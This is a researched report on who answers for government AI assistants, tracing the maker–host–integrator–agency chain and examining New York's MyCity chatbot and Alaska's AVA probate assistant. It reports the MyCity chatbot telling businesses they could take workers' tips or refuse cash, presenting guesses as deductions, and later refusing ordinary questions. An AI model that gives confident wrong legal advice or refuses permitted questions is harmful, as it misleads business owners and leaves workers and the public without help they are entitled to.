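# Who Is Responsible for What a Government AI Assistant Says

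## The parts of a government assistant and who controls each

A government AI assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary language on behalf of a public body. Some assistants answer the public's questions about taxes, permits or court forms. Others help officials search guidance or draft text. The main component is a large language model, which is software trained on a huge amount of text to produce a likely continuation of the text it receives. City, state and national governments in the United States, Britain and Canada have tried such assistants, and some of the assistants have given people wrong information about the law.

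Few public bodies build an AI assistant alone. Four parties usually take part. The model maker trains the language model and sets its default behavior. The cloud host runs the model on its servers and passes requests to it. The integrator turns the model into a working assistant by adding instructions, documents, filters and an interface. The agency is the public body that offers the assistant under its own name. One organization can hold several of these roles. For example, a large technology company may be both maker and host, and an agency with its own engineers may be its own integrator.

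The terms for these roles vary. A US procurement clause distinguishes four supplier roles, while the EU AI Act mainly uses two, provider and deployer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts the model, which is roughly the integrator. In the Act, however, the deployer is the organization that uses the finished system.

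*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) lists three parties that could be to blame when an assistant gets something wrong: the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system and the vendor that built it. Choosing among them requires knowing which part failed, but much of the research is vague about parts. The typology found that many highly cited papers on AI in government never specify what kind of system they studied.

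### The path of one question

In a hypothetical city, every shop has had to accept cash since January. When a shopkeeper asks the city's assistant, "Can I keep my shop cashless?", it wrongly answers yes.

The question first goes into the interface, the chat window on the city's website. The integrator builds it, and the agency decides where it appears, its name and the warning beside the text box. Anyone who visits the site can see changes to these things, but almost no changes to the later parts of the system.

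An input guardrail then checks the cashless question and lets it through. A guardrail is a check that can block, replace or redirect a question or an answer. An input guardrail typically stops abuse, off-topic requests and attempts to override the assistant's instructions. The integrator chooses the topics and how strict the guardrail is. If the guardrail is a ready-made product, its supplier, often the cloud host, can also change how it sorts questions. The integrator may notice such a change only because refusals go up or down.

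The next step is retrieval. The software searches a chosen set of documents, in this case the city's own web pages, and gives the model the few passages that match best, so that the model answers from them. Two groups who may never meet control this step. The agency's web editors change the pages, and the integrator decides which pages enter the search index, how the software cuts them into passages and how often it refreshes its copy. An editor who corrects the payments page on Monday sees the correction on the website but cannot see that the index still holds Friday's version.

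The software adds a system prompt to the question and the passages. This is a set of standing instructions, normally hidden from the user, that the model receives before the question. It might require the model to answer only from the passages, keep to three sentences and sound encouraging to small businesses. The integrator writes this prompt, sometimes with the agency's approval, but there may be others. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias that enters through system prompts, points out that every organization in the chain can add its own prompt but can't see the others. The agency may therefore have a complete copy of its integrator's instructions and still not know everything the model received.

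The cloud host passes this bundle to the model, which generates an answer. The model maker can retrain the model or change its safety settings, and the host decides which versions to offer. Suppliers can also change their terms or withdraw a service, as Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) note in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. The agency and the integrator can do little more than choose a model and a version.

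Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) state in *LAAF* that accountability breaks most often at the boundary between the model maker and the organization using the model. Their paper is a systematic review of accountability for language-model applications. They searched five databases, found 4,512 records, kept 122 studies and added 12 regulatory and standards documents. They sort the material into four layers: the model's origin, the application built on it, human review, and governance and redress. An organization can impose rules on its own reviewers and on the application, but it can influence the model maker only through its choice of model, the contract and whatever duties the law creates. It usually cannot even compel the maker to notify it of an update. The review leaves a tally of real failures by layer to future work, so "most often" is only an informed judgment.

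An output guardrail may now compare the draft answer with the retrieved passages. Chaturvedi and colleagues define a score *g*(*x*, *R*) between 0 and 1 for how far the passages *R* support the claims in the answer *x*, and the check flags the answer when *g*(*x*, *R*) < *τ*. In their worked example, the reference documents support three claims out of four, so the score is 0.75. A threshold *τ* of 0.85 stops the answer, while 0.70 would have let it through. A higher threshold lets through fewer wrong answers but causes more refusals, so setting it is a policy decision. The integrator usually sets it, and an agency that never asks what the threshold is leaves that decision to its contractor.

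The layered scheme assumes that a person reads the output before anybody acts on it, as a doctor reads a draft summary, but nobody checks the assistant's answer before it reaches the shopkeeper. For systems like this, the review puts more weight on abstention, meaning that the assistant declines to answer when support is weak, and on monitoring afterwards. The review describes the scheme as a synthesis of the literature that nobody has yet validated in use.

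Finally, the software should log the question, the passages retrieved, the instructions and model version in use, and the answer. The integrator usually decides what the log includes and how long to keep it, while the host keeps separate traffic records. The agency can read either set only if its contracts give it access, and the shopkeeper has at most a screenshot.

### Five causes of the same wrong answer

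The word "yes" on the shopkeeper's screen could have come from any of five faults.

| Cause | What happened | Record that would show it | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated page | The city's payments page still carried last year's rule | The retrieved passage, with the page's revision history | The agency's web editors |
| Failed search | The new rule was on the website, but the search returned an old copy or a page about card fees | The list of passages retrieved, with the contents of the index that day | The integrator |
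| Bad instruction | The right passage arrived, but the system prompt pushed the model toward short, encouraging replies | Every system prompt in force, with dates and authors of changes | The integrator, or whoever added the prompt |
| Model error | Passage and instructions were sound, and the model still produced "yes" | The model version and settings, with repeat runs of the same request | The model maker; the integrator can switch models |
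| Missed check | The answer contradicted the passage, and the output guardrail let it through | The guardrail's score, its threshold and whether it was on | The integrator, or the host if it supplies the guardrail |

An investigator would start with the passages in the log. If they include the old rule and nothing newer, either the page or the index was out of date, and the investigator can tell which from the page's revision history. If the editors had already corrected the page, the fault lies with the integrator rather than the agency.

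If the right passage did reach the model, the way to tell a bad instruction from a model error is to run the logged request again without the suspect instruction. Models vary from run to run, so one repeat proves little. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a way to measure this variation, which is to group the answers by meaning and compute the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share. Ten answers split into groups of seven, two and one have an entropy of about 0.80, which suggests an unstable answer. The maximum for three groups is 1.10, and complete agreement gives zero. Ten identical wrong answers also give zero, so the measure misses a consistent error. The experiment also needs the version of the model that answered the shopkeeper, which the host may have retired by the time anyone complains.

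A check can miss an error only if something else has already gone wrong. The check described above would not catch the outdated page, because the answer matches the passage and the error is in the passage.

Some failures do not fit any row of the table. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, write that the organization at the end of the chain may not know the risks it carries because suppliers keep what they know confidential, because suppliers do not know either, or because the risk arises only when the parts interact. Suppose the host moves the city to a newer model that follows the three-sentence instruction more strictly than its predecessor did, and so leaves out the sentence about the cash rule. The instruction had been harmless for a year, and the new model may be better on every test its maker ran. Cobbe and colleagues argue more generally that testing each component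 under different assumptions is not enough to test the whole system.

To sort out a case like that, an investigator needs one record that covers all the parts. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes what it would contain. The paper uses a hypothetical bank whose assistant steers a customer toward an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's reviewers need the model version, prompt templates and settings from that day. They also need to know who approved the release, on what conditions, and whether anyone pushed through an emergency fix. In many organizations, according to the paper, these facts are scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads. The paper proposes a single chronological ledger that records human decisions, such as an approval or a waiver of a normal control, alongside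 technical events, such as a new prompt or a triggered guardrail.

The ledger has a simple defense against tampering. Each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from the entry's content together with the fingerprint of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*entry*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Anyone who alters entry 40 changes its fingerprint and breaks the link to entry 41. Someone who controls the entire file could still alter entry 40 and recompute everything after it. The paper's option of anchoring the ledger with an outside timestamping service therefore matters when the agency or the integrator might be investigating itself. For companies that refuse to share raw logs, the paper proposes signed pointers. A host could publish a model version and a few fingerprints that let an auditor connect the host's records to the agency's without reading the raw logs.

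Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that the idea takes little extra code. The library covers part of the design, and they leave for later studies whether it helps investigators work better. They note that an audit trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another, so the repeat runs are still necessary. For privacy, the library keeps a fingerprint of each request and response, plus an optional short preview, instead of the full text. With a log like that, the city could confirm an exact copy of the answer if the shopkeeper had saved one, but it could not otherwise recover the answer.

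### Four senses of answering for an assistant

Suppose an inspector now fines the shopkeeper $500. Someone who should "answer for" the assistant might have to explain what happened, correct the fault, compensate the shopkeeper or face a penalty. With four parties involved, these responsibilities can easily fall to different parties, though people treat them as the same thing.

Whoever can read the log, often the integrator, can explain what the assistant said. The last column of the table shows who can correct each part. The shopkeeper bears the $500 loss unless a law or contract obliges somebody to compensate them. A penalty might be a lost contract, a regulator's fine or a reprimand for an official. A party can meet one of these responsibilities without taking on the others, so the city could correct its page within the hour without ever explaining the mistake, and the integrator could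 explain it well and owe nothing.

Cobbe and colleagues use a definition of accountability in which an actor gives an account of its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, and the forum judges the account and may impose consequences. An explanation posted on a company blog doesn't meet this definition, because nobody with power over the company has to accept it. There is much more published advice on how to explain a wrong answer than on who should pay for it. In the 122 studies that Chaturvedi and colleagues coded, disclosure and human oversight dominated, while enforcement and redress came up least.

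Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that a company or an agency can be made to pay even if, as some people object, it is not a moral agent and so cannot be guilty. A fine still deters, and compensation still makes up for the victim's loss. Organizations also tend to have the money. Responsibility is harder to settle for the people inside them.

### Many hands and the accountability horizon

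Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a decision that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson thought the two usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everybody together, distort the idea of responsibility, and defended holding individuals responsible instead. In the 2017 essay, personal responsibility requires that the person's act or omission be a cause of the outcome and that the person not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

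Under these tests, more people are responsible than one might expect. The web editor who left the old rule online helped cause the shopkeeper's fine. Not knowing that the rule had changed is an excuse only if the ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. The manager who approved the assistant did not need to foresee this particular error. It is enough that errors of this kind were likely on a website with thousands of pages of different ages. Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because it would clear everyone involved. Responsibility is easier to assign when the outcome is described narrowly, as someone's failure to update the payments page in January rather than as "the chatbot's bad advice", which perhaps nobody in particular caused.

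These contributors mostly work within one organization. Cobbe and colleagues argue that software built from other companies' services changes the problem, since each company controls its own component and typically nobody controls the whole chain. Each company may also understand little about others even one or two steps away in the chain, a limit they call the "accountability horizon." In the example, the model maker does not know that the city changed its cash rule, and the city does not know what the maker changed in the model. The city also needs its host far more than the host needs the city.

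The horizon makes Thompson's test of ignorance harder to apply. The city could not see the model update, but it could have asked for notice of updates in its contract. If it never asked, its ignorance begins to look negligent. A small city might answer that no large supplier would have agreed. Whether ignorance excuses the city then depends on its bargaining power, which neither of Thompson's tests covers directly.

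Engineers often think their job ends with the parts of the system they can see. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged possible harms but saw dealing with them as someone else's job. One, whose tools were very general, compared himself to a maker of pipe machinery whose customer produces gun barrels: "I didn't make the gun." Another, who built translation demonstrations out of existing parts, believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead who worked much closer to the customer was glad that program managers stood between him and the users. Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the ordinary practice of splitting software into parts so that people can work on one without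 understanding the others.

The interviews took place before most current assistants existed, and they record what engineers believed, not how anyone behaved after a failure. They also contain exceptions. One engineer wanted his employer to tell him where his work ended up, and one company cancelled a contract over a customer's widely reported misuse of its software. So companies can consider how customers use their software when their own reputation is at stake.

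Together, these attitudes leave the shopkeeper in what *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls a "nobody's fault" environment. The study adds that poor records obscure who can repair a fault as well as who committed it. Using fewer contractors would not necessarily help. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine conditions under which accountability for AI fails, and only some of them involve supply chains between organizations. Responsibility also becomes diluted among teams inside a single organization. A city that built its assistant entirely in-house could still have a web team, a legal department and an IT office that each assumed another had checked the cash rule.

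*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) links about 9,700 organizations, based on relationships that a language model extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. The documents came from Google searches that started from 36 model makers and ran month by month from November 2022. The network is useful for seeing, for instance, which hosts carry which makers' models, but it leaves out private deals, and its coverage is densest around the large model makers. For a city assistant, the missing links are probably the ones that matter, such as the contract between the city and a small local integrator. Procurement records are a better place to look for those.

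Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated organization at the end of the chain primarily responsible, while giving its suppliers duties in proportion to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Thompson proposes that, before anything fails, the organization should name individuals who must watch how the structure works and change it when it is faulty, so that someone is responsible if this isn't done. Thompson concedes that it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by adding more of them. For the city, the proposal would mean a named person for the pages, for the index, for the prompts, for the choice of model version and for the guardrail's threshold. Thompson also wants these overseers to be both knowledgeable and independent, but the people who know the most about how a government assistant works often work for the integrator.

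## New York City's MyCity chatbot: wrong legal advice from launch to shutdown

New York City offered business owners an AI chatbot from October 2023 until early February 2026. The chatbot was part of MyCity, a web portal that Mayor Eric Adams had promised as a single entry point for city services. Adams announced the chatbot on October 16, 2023, alongside a plan for responsible use of AI in city government. Government Technology's *NYC Releases AI Action Plan, Business-Focused AI Chatbot* (2023) described the chatbot as a beta, an early version still being tested. It ran on Azure AI, Microsoft's cloud service for language models, and drew on more than 2,000 pages of the city's business website.

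The city promised a lot for a chatbot still in beta. The press release, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023), offered owners "trusted information" from those pages. At the launch event, owners were told they could ask the chatbot questions instead of scanning one web page after another, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023). Our Time Press' *Mayor Adams Launches Artificial Intelligence to Improve City Services* quotes Adams as saying that the city had kept the chatbot within "what we know is accurate information", so people would get the right answers.

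### What the testers asked

Reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, tested the chatbot with questions that an employer, shopkeeper or landlord might ask. Their story, *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, appeared on March 29, 2024, jointly with the New York newsrooms THE CITY and Documented. The following week, *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*, a Reuters report, described another of the chatbot's errors, this one about the minimum wage.

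| Question | Chatbot's answer | The rule at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No. Section 196-d of the state Labor Law forbids it |
| May a restaurant or store refuse cash? | Yes, because no city rule requires it to take cash | No. Stores have had to accept cash since November 2020 |
| Must a landlord accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
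| What is the minimum wage? | $15 an hour | $16 an hour, since the start of 2024 |

The Markup's reporters also got wrong answers about notice of schedule changes and about whether funeral homes may hide their prices, and they found similar errors in other languages. Rosalind Black, the citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC, then tried the chatbot. It told her that landlords could lock tenants out and charge any rent they liked, although many of the city's apartments are rent-stabilized. On April 3, the chatbot suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*. It also said that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten if it told the customers.

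The chatbot sometimes gave different answers to the same question. It once correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept housing vouchers, but when ten staff members each asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. Quartz repeated two of the tests and got the right answer on vouchers and the wrong one on tips.

Ten wrong answers out of ten are hard to dismiss as a fluke, at least for that question at that time. But the tests can't be used to calculate an overall error rate, because The Markup did not publish how many questions it asked, and reporters tend to concentrate on questions where a wrong answer would do damage. A spokesperson for the city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) told The Markup that the chatbot had given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers", but did not say how many people had received inaccurate ones.

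### How a page on reporting tips became permission to take them

Boing Boing, in *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024), reprinted the chatbot's answer about tips in full. The answer opens with a plain yes. It then gives two rules from the city's Payroll and Tip Reporting page: employers must report the tips that their employees declare, and employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must declare all of them. It continues, "Therefore, as an employer, you are allowed to take a portion", and ends by referring the reader to the same page for more information.

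The two reporting rules are correct, so an outdated page does not explain the error. But the rules concern tax records and don't determine who keeps the money. The search probably failed first, since it returned a page about tips that did not address the question. Either the index held no page on who may keep tips, or the search ranked that page too low. The model should then have replied that the city's pages did not settle the question, but it presented a guess as a deduction.

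An output guardrail could have caught this. The answer contains three claims, and the cited page supports only the two about reporting. Its support score, as Chaturvedi and colleagues define it, is 2/3, or about 0.67, which is below even the lower of their two example thresholds, 0.70. A real scoring program might have treated the "therefore" as valid and scored the answer higher. Nobody outside the project knows whether the chatbot had such a guardrail in March 2024.

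*CIVI* (2026), a benchmark of questions about government in Canada, the United States and Australia, includes a procedure for telling search failures from reading failures. It traces what the system searched for and tests how the system answers when given the source directly. For the tips answer, an investigator would add the text of section 196-d to the retrieved passages and ask again. If the answer changed to no, the missing passage was the main problem; if it stayed yes, the model had misread the text. *CIVI* traced 72.1 percent of failures across ten models to retrieval, which is consistent with a missing page here. But those systems are newer than MyCity, and an average doesn't show why a particular answer was wrong.

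The error about cash probably had a related cause. The chatbot stated that New York had no regulation on the subject, and a model that receives no passage about a rule can easily answer that none exists. Yet the city had published both rules. Entrepreneur found the cash rule in the city's consumer and worker protection policies, and Quartz found the voucher rule on the city's website. The chatbot's home page described its source as information from the Department of Small Business Services, a different department. If the other departments' pages were outside the index, the limit that Adams had offered as a guarantee of accuracy helped cause the errors. The city has not published a list of the indexed pages, so this remains an inference.

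The minimum wage error was of a different kind, because the chatbot's figure of $15 had been correct until the end of 2023. The chatbot may have used an old page, an old copy of a corrected page, or a figure the model had learned in training. Entrepreneur found another error of this type, about a rule on credit card surcharges that had taken effect only that February.

### The city's defense and the disclaimer

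Adams acknowledged on April 2, 2024 that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online. He argued that new technology improves only through real use and that "only those who are fearful" would withdraw it. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to MapQuest, an online map service that also made mistakes at first.

The comparison leaves out how long an error can go unnoticed. A driver given wrong directions usually finds out the same day, but a restaurant owner who takes a share of the tips may not learn of the mistake until a worker complains or an inspector comes. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible" in the Associated Press story. Other cities had chosen more limited but more predictable tools. The chief information officer of Los Angeles told the AP that the city's chatbots used closely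 curated content and no large language model.

When The Markup tested the chatbot, the home page already carried a small note that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content" and a suggestion to check answers against the links provided. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* reported that the city posted a stronger, more prominent notice after The Markup published its findings. It called the chatbot a beta product, told users to double-check every answer, and warned them not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice.

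The first notice is a weak defense of the city's conduct. "Occasionally" poorly describes a voucher answer that was wrong ten times out of ten. The same page described the chatbot as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", so a reader had to weigh a small caution against the city's own endorsement. Checking the links did not help much either, because many answers had none and the link in the tips answer led to a page that did not address the question. A careful owner who clicked on it would have found the two reporting rules exactly as the chatbot had stated them and might have trusted its conclusion more.

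The second notice was clearer, but it contradicted the purpose of the service. The launch announcement had listed compliance with codes and regulations, and ways to avoid violations and fines, among the chatbot's subjects. These are legal questions, so a business owner who followed the notice could not rely on the chatbot to answer them. The notice also directed owners back to the web pages that the chatbot was meant to save them from having to use.

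The city had changed the interface, but the chatbot's answers could still contradict it. When The Markup asked on April 2 whether it could use the chatbot for professional business advice, the chatbot said yes. Some answers that week included a new statement that the chatbot was not a lawyer, which suggests that somebody was also editing the system prompt or changing the model's settings.

Kevin Kim, commissioner of the Department of Small Business Services, had set a stricter standard before the new notice appeared. At a panel in March 2024, he mentioned the dispute over an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds. "That can't happen to government," Kim said, adding that a city could not lose that kind of trust even once. No New York court appears to have considered whether a disclaimer would protect the city in a case over this chatbot.

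### Who built the chatbot and who explained it

Public accounts disagree about who the integrator was. The city comptroller's auditors wrote that OTI developed the chatbot. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, said in written testimony to the City Council that Microsoft was responsible for building it (*Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects*, 2024). Rakesh Malhotra, co-founder of another company, Nuvalence, told the March panel that Nuvalence had partnered with Commissioner Kim's office on the tool.

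Microsoft hosted the chatbot on its cloud. The model came from OpenAI, at least from May 2024, when a City of New York release log records an upgrade to GPT-4 Turbo. The city's register of algorithmic tools, as summarized by City & State (2026), also lists OpenAI's ChatGPT as used in the chatbot. Microsoft declined to comment to The Markup in March, then told the Associated Press in April that it was working with city employees to make the answers accurate and "grounded on the city's official documentation". By that account, Microsoft was helping to fix the connection between the answers and the city's pages, which goes beyond renting out servers.

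Nuvalence's exact work is harder to establish. Malhotra recalled that the question in every conversation with Kim's team had been "How do we get to yes?", and that they treated concerns as something to work through but not as a reason to slow down. He also told the audience to "expect some bumps." These remarks show that the company and the department discussed risks before the public knew of the errors, but not whether Nuvalence wrote the system prompt, prepared the index or tested the answers.

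By September 2024, OTI was running the chatbot. Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, told the Council that his staff maintained it and that the city paid for the vendor's licenses, some of which might include professional support. He also said that the office collected data on what people asked and how accurate the answers were (citymeetings.nyc, *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity*, 2024). OTI was therefore best placed to know about errors. Its records before March 2024 are not public, so it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed the tips answer before the reporters did.

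Neither Microsoft nor City Hall ever publicly explained the cause of the errors. Neither responded when Reuters asked what was producing them and how they might be fixed, according to the copy of the Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News. OTI promised to "significantly mitigate inaccurate answers" as soon as the following week. The city's release log lists "Response Risk Mitigation" in April 2024 and the change of model in May. The city could therefore have changed the instructions, the checks and the model within a few weeks, and no outsider could tell which change had fixed which answer.

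The contracts would normally show who was responsible for what, but according to Brennan, the city's master agreement with Microsoft was not public. She also quoted a city report that described the chatbot's training data as "proprietary to the vendor", and took this as a refusal by Microsoft to account for it. The training data would probably not have explained the chatbot's answer about tips. The system prompt, the list of indexed pages and the passages retrieved for that question would have been more useful, but none of these is public.

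New York's Local Law 35 requires city agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use, including the commercial name, the purpose and the type of data collected. An OTI official confirmed to the Council that the law does not expressly require agencies to disclose contract terms or subcontractors' names, and that they need not report what they paid (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements*, 2024). An annual list of tools also does not replace incident reports. Journalists gave the first detailed public account of the chatbot's failure.

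### The narrowed chatbot and the audit

Over the next year the city made the chatbot more cautious. Groz (2025) observed in *How Eric Adams's MyCity Portal Became a $100 Million Question Mark* that by March 2025 it worked like a search engine for the business site and directed users back to the site's pages. That month OTI also expanded the chatbot's range of topics by adding articles from 311, the city's general information service.

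The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report* (2025) on MyCity, published on December 30 under Comptroller Brad Lander, examined the results as part of a review of the whole portal. By then the chatbot often failed by refusing to answer. When the auditors asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from the property line, the chatbot replied that it had no information and knew only about New York City government topics. They asked again and got a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result, and so could moving one word in a question about summer camps. OTI had itself reviewed 48 questions the chatbot should have answered and found that the chatbot had failed to answer 23, including one about who the mayor was.

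The audit doesn't show whether the chatbot still made the old errors. The auditors' tests included the wrong answers reported in the press, but the examples they published are refusals and inconsistencies. A chatbot that refuses more questions gives less illegal advice but is also less useful. This one's responses could change with capitalization, which suggests that nobody had tuned that balance carefully.

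OTI and the auditors also disagreed about how to calculate the rate of negative feedback. OTI claimed an accuracy rate above 95 percent and negative feedback on about 2.25 percent of responses. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but clicked thumbs up or thumbs down only 70 times. Fifty of those clicks, or 71 percent, were negative. Dividing the 50 by all the questions gives a rate close to OTI's, but this treats everyone who did not click as satisfied. The auditors' percentage could overstate dissatisfaction, because annoyed users may be more likely to click.

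OTI calculated the chatbot's accuracy rate by dividing by the number of prompts it recorded. When the auditors divided by the number of questions asked instead, they got between 84.8 and 92.7 percent for August. If about half of the two months' questions were asked in August, roughly 80 to 170 of them did not get an answer that OTI rated as accurate. OTI's weekly reports for that month recorded no inconsistent responses, although the auditors had found some by asking the same question twice.

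The audit made seven recommendations:

- review whether to continue, change or end the MyCity project
- write a detailed plan with costs and deadlines
- set up a dedicated project management team
- hold vendors to their deliverables, budgets and standards
- add eligibility alerts to the childcare application
- meet the city's own standards for website performance
- run structured tests that try to make the chatbot fail, a practice known as red-teaming

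OTI disagreed with all seven. In response to the last, it said it already did red-teaming and reviewed the chatbot's responses every week. Its evidence of red-teaming was a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which the auditors found was not detailed enough to show whether anyone had tested for wrong or inconsistent answers. A thorough test would have been a large job. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) estimates that a business chatbot in New York has to respect about 2,000 separate legal provisions, though a language model helped with the count.

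OTI said that every MyCity contract had a city project manager who approved the work. The auditors had asked for proof that one planning contractor, Innovative Business Concepts, had delivered the roadmap, detailed plans and cost estimates in its contracts, for which the city had paid $2.5 million. OTI did not provide proof that satisfied them. It argued that the firm had worked only from July to September 2022, that its plans were just a starting point, and that the auditors were judging a flexible project by the rules of a rigid one. That last argument is partly reasonable for a portal that changed every few months, but it doesn't address the complaint about the chatbot, because a flexible project can still keep records of its tests.

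### What it cost and how it ended

The chatbot's known cost was a small part of MyCity's budget, about 0.6 percent. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building the chatbot's foundations cost nearly $600,000 and that the cost of maintaining it was unclear. The audit puts the cost of the entire MyCity program at more than $100 million as of October 2025, spread over more than 120 agreements with about 50 vendors. That money paid for the childcare application, the jobs and business sites, and the shared software behind them.

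The larger figure still matters for the chatbot because it shows how hard the suppliers were to trace. Groz found that most of the money went through delivery orders, which are purchases under long-standing master agreements. These orders have no spending cap, and the city often does not register them with the comptroller. Eight companies held the orders and brought in other firms, which city regulators never examined. OTI declined to tell Groz what the orders had bought.

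Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and soon faced a $12 billion budget gap. He named the chatbot as a possible saving, calling it "functionally unusable" and putting its cost at around half a million dollars, but conceded that cutting it would not close the gap. His spokesperson told The Markup that a member of the transition team had seen the newsroom's reporting and suggested the cut. By February 4, the city had taken the chatbot offline. Visitors to its page found a notice that the beta test had ended and a referral to the city's main website.

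In October 2026 Mamdani's administration proposed a rule against automated customer service that repeatedly gives people irrelevant or incorrect information. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) describes the rule as aimed at companies. In April 2026 OTI was still developing its own process for assessing the risks of AI, according to a state audit covered by Smart Cities Dive.

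### Who bore the loss

No published account identifies anyone who was fined, was sued or lost money after following the chatbot's advice, and none mentions compensation. The closest thing to a complaint came through Andrew Rigie, head of the NYC Hospitality Alliance, a restaurant and bar association. A business owner had alerted him to inaccurate answers, and he had seen errors himself. The Markup noted that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on the inaccurate answers.

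The chatbot's page promised to delete data within 30 days, except for reviews to improve the answers, and Fraser testified that OTI did not collect information that identified users. This protected users' privacy, but it also meant that when OTI learned in March 2024 that the chatbot's answer about tips was wrong, it had no way to contact the employers who had received that answer.

Workers and tenants would also have been affected, and sooner than those employers. Waiters would have lost money if a restaurant owner took a share of their tips on the chatbot's advice, and a tenant with a voucher would have lost an apartment if a landlord turned them away. They would never have seen the disclaimer, and they would have had little reason to suspect that a city chatbot was involved.

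## Alaska's court assistant and Cal Fire's chatbot: agencies that relied on a small integrator

MyCity had so many suppliers that public accounts still disagree about who built its chatbot. The division of work is easier to follow at two other American public bodies, which each relied on one small integrator. Alaska's court system worked with LawDroid, a company that builds AI tools for courts and legal aid groups, on an assistant for probate, the court process that transfers a dead person's property. Cal Fire, California's Department of Forestry and Fire Protection, got a wildfire chatbot from Citibot, a South Carolina company that sells chatbots to local governments. Neither company makes its own models, so each has to adapt when its model maker releases or withdraws one.

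### AVA's three-month plan

Alaska's courts already ran a family law helpline, where court employees give free guidance on matters such as divorce. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, wanted a low-cost version for probate. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that supports courts, provided the first grant, and LawDroid's founder, Tom Martin, did the technical work. The result was the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA).

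The team expected to finish in three months. In February 2025, *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) described AVA as already in its final testing phase. By January 2026 the project had been running for "well over a year and three months", according to Aubrie Souza, an NCSC consultant quoted in NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026). The court released AVA that month, according to the court managers' podcast Court Leader's Advantage (2026), so the final testing phase had lasted most of a year.

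The court's legal team had built AVA's document collection by hand. They took common questions from the court's own material and paired them with approved answers for AVA to draw on, according to *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, Cyberjustice Laboratory's summary of an NCSC webinar. Beagle+, a similar legal assistant in British Columbia, instead checks its source websites for changes every night, so it can pick up a corrected page by the next day. In Alaska, somebody has to correct both the page and the matching question-and-answer pair, but the court's lawyers have read everything that AVA is supposed to answer from.

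AVA still invented facts. When the testers asked where to get legal help, it pointed them to the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. Souza said the team had this trouble with every model, although the chatbot was supposed to use only its approved material. Restricting retrieval controls which passages the model receives, but it doesn't erase what the model learned in training. Most states have a law school, so a model that receives no useful passage can answer as if Alaska had one too. Martin also worked to stop AVA from searching the wider web, but that doesn't remove what the model learned in training either.

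The testers also caught AVA inferring wrong legal principles, much as New York's chatbot had inferred a right to take tips. The Cyberjustice Laboratory summary of a second webinar credits the vetted collection with a dramatic drop in such errors. But almost a year later, Marz still cited "some inaccuracies and some incompleteness" as reasons to expect less of AVA.

Other corrections concerned tone. Test users were already tired of condolences from everyone they knew and complained that early versions offered too much sympathy, so Souza and Martin took the condolences out.

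### From 91 test questions to 16

To measure accuracy, the court's team wrote 91 questions that people might ask about probate, such as which form would transfer a dead relative's car into the user's name. According to Court Leader's Advantage, team members put each question to AVA, recorded the answer and judged its accuracy and clarity. LawDroid then adjusted AVA to bring its answers closer to the approved content.

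The court therefore had its own staff check LawDroid's work. In March 2025, Runyon said the court's project team consisted of the court administrator, the chief technology officer, a webmaster and two or three staff attorneys, who were needed to review content, test and give feedback. A weakness of this arrangement is that some of the people checking the answers had also prepared the source material. If they had misunderstood a rule when they wrote an approved answer, they would probably have marked AVA correct for repeating the mistake.

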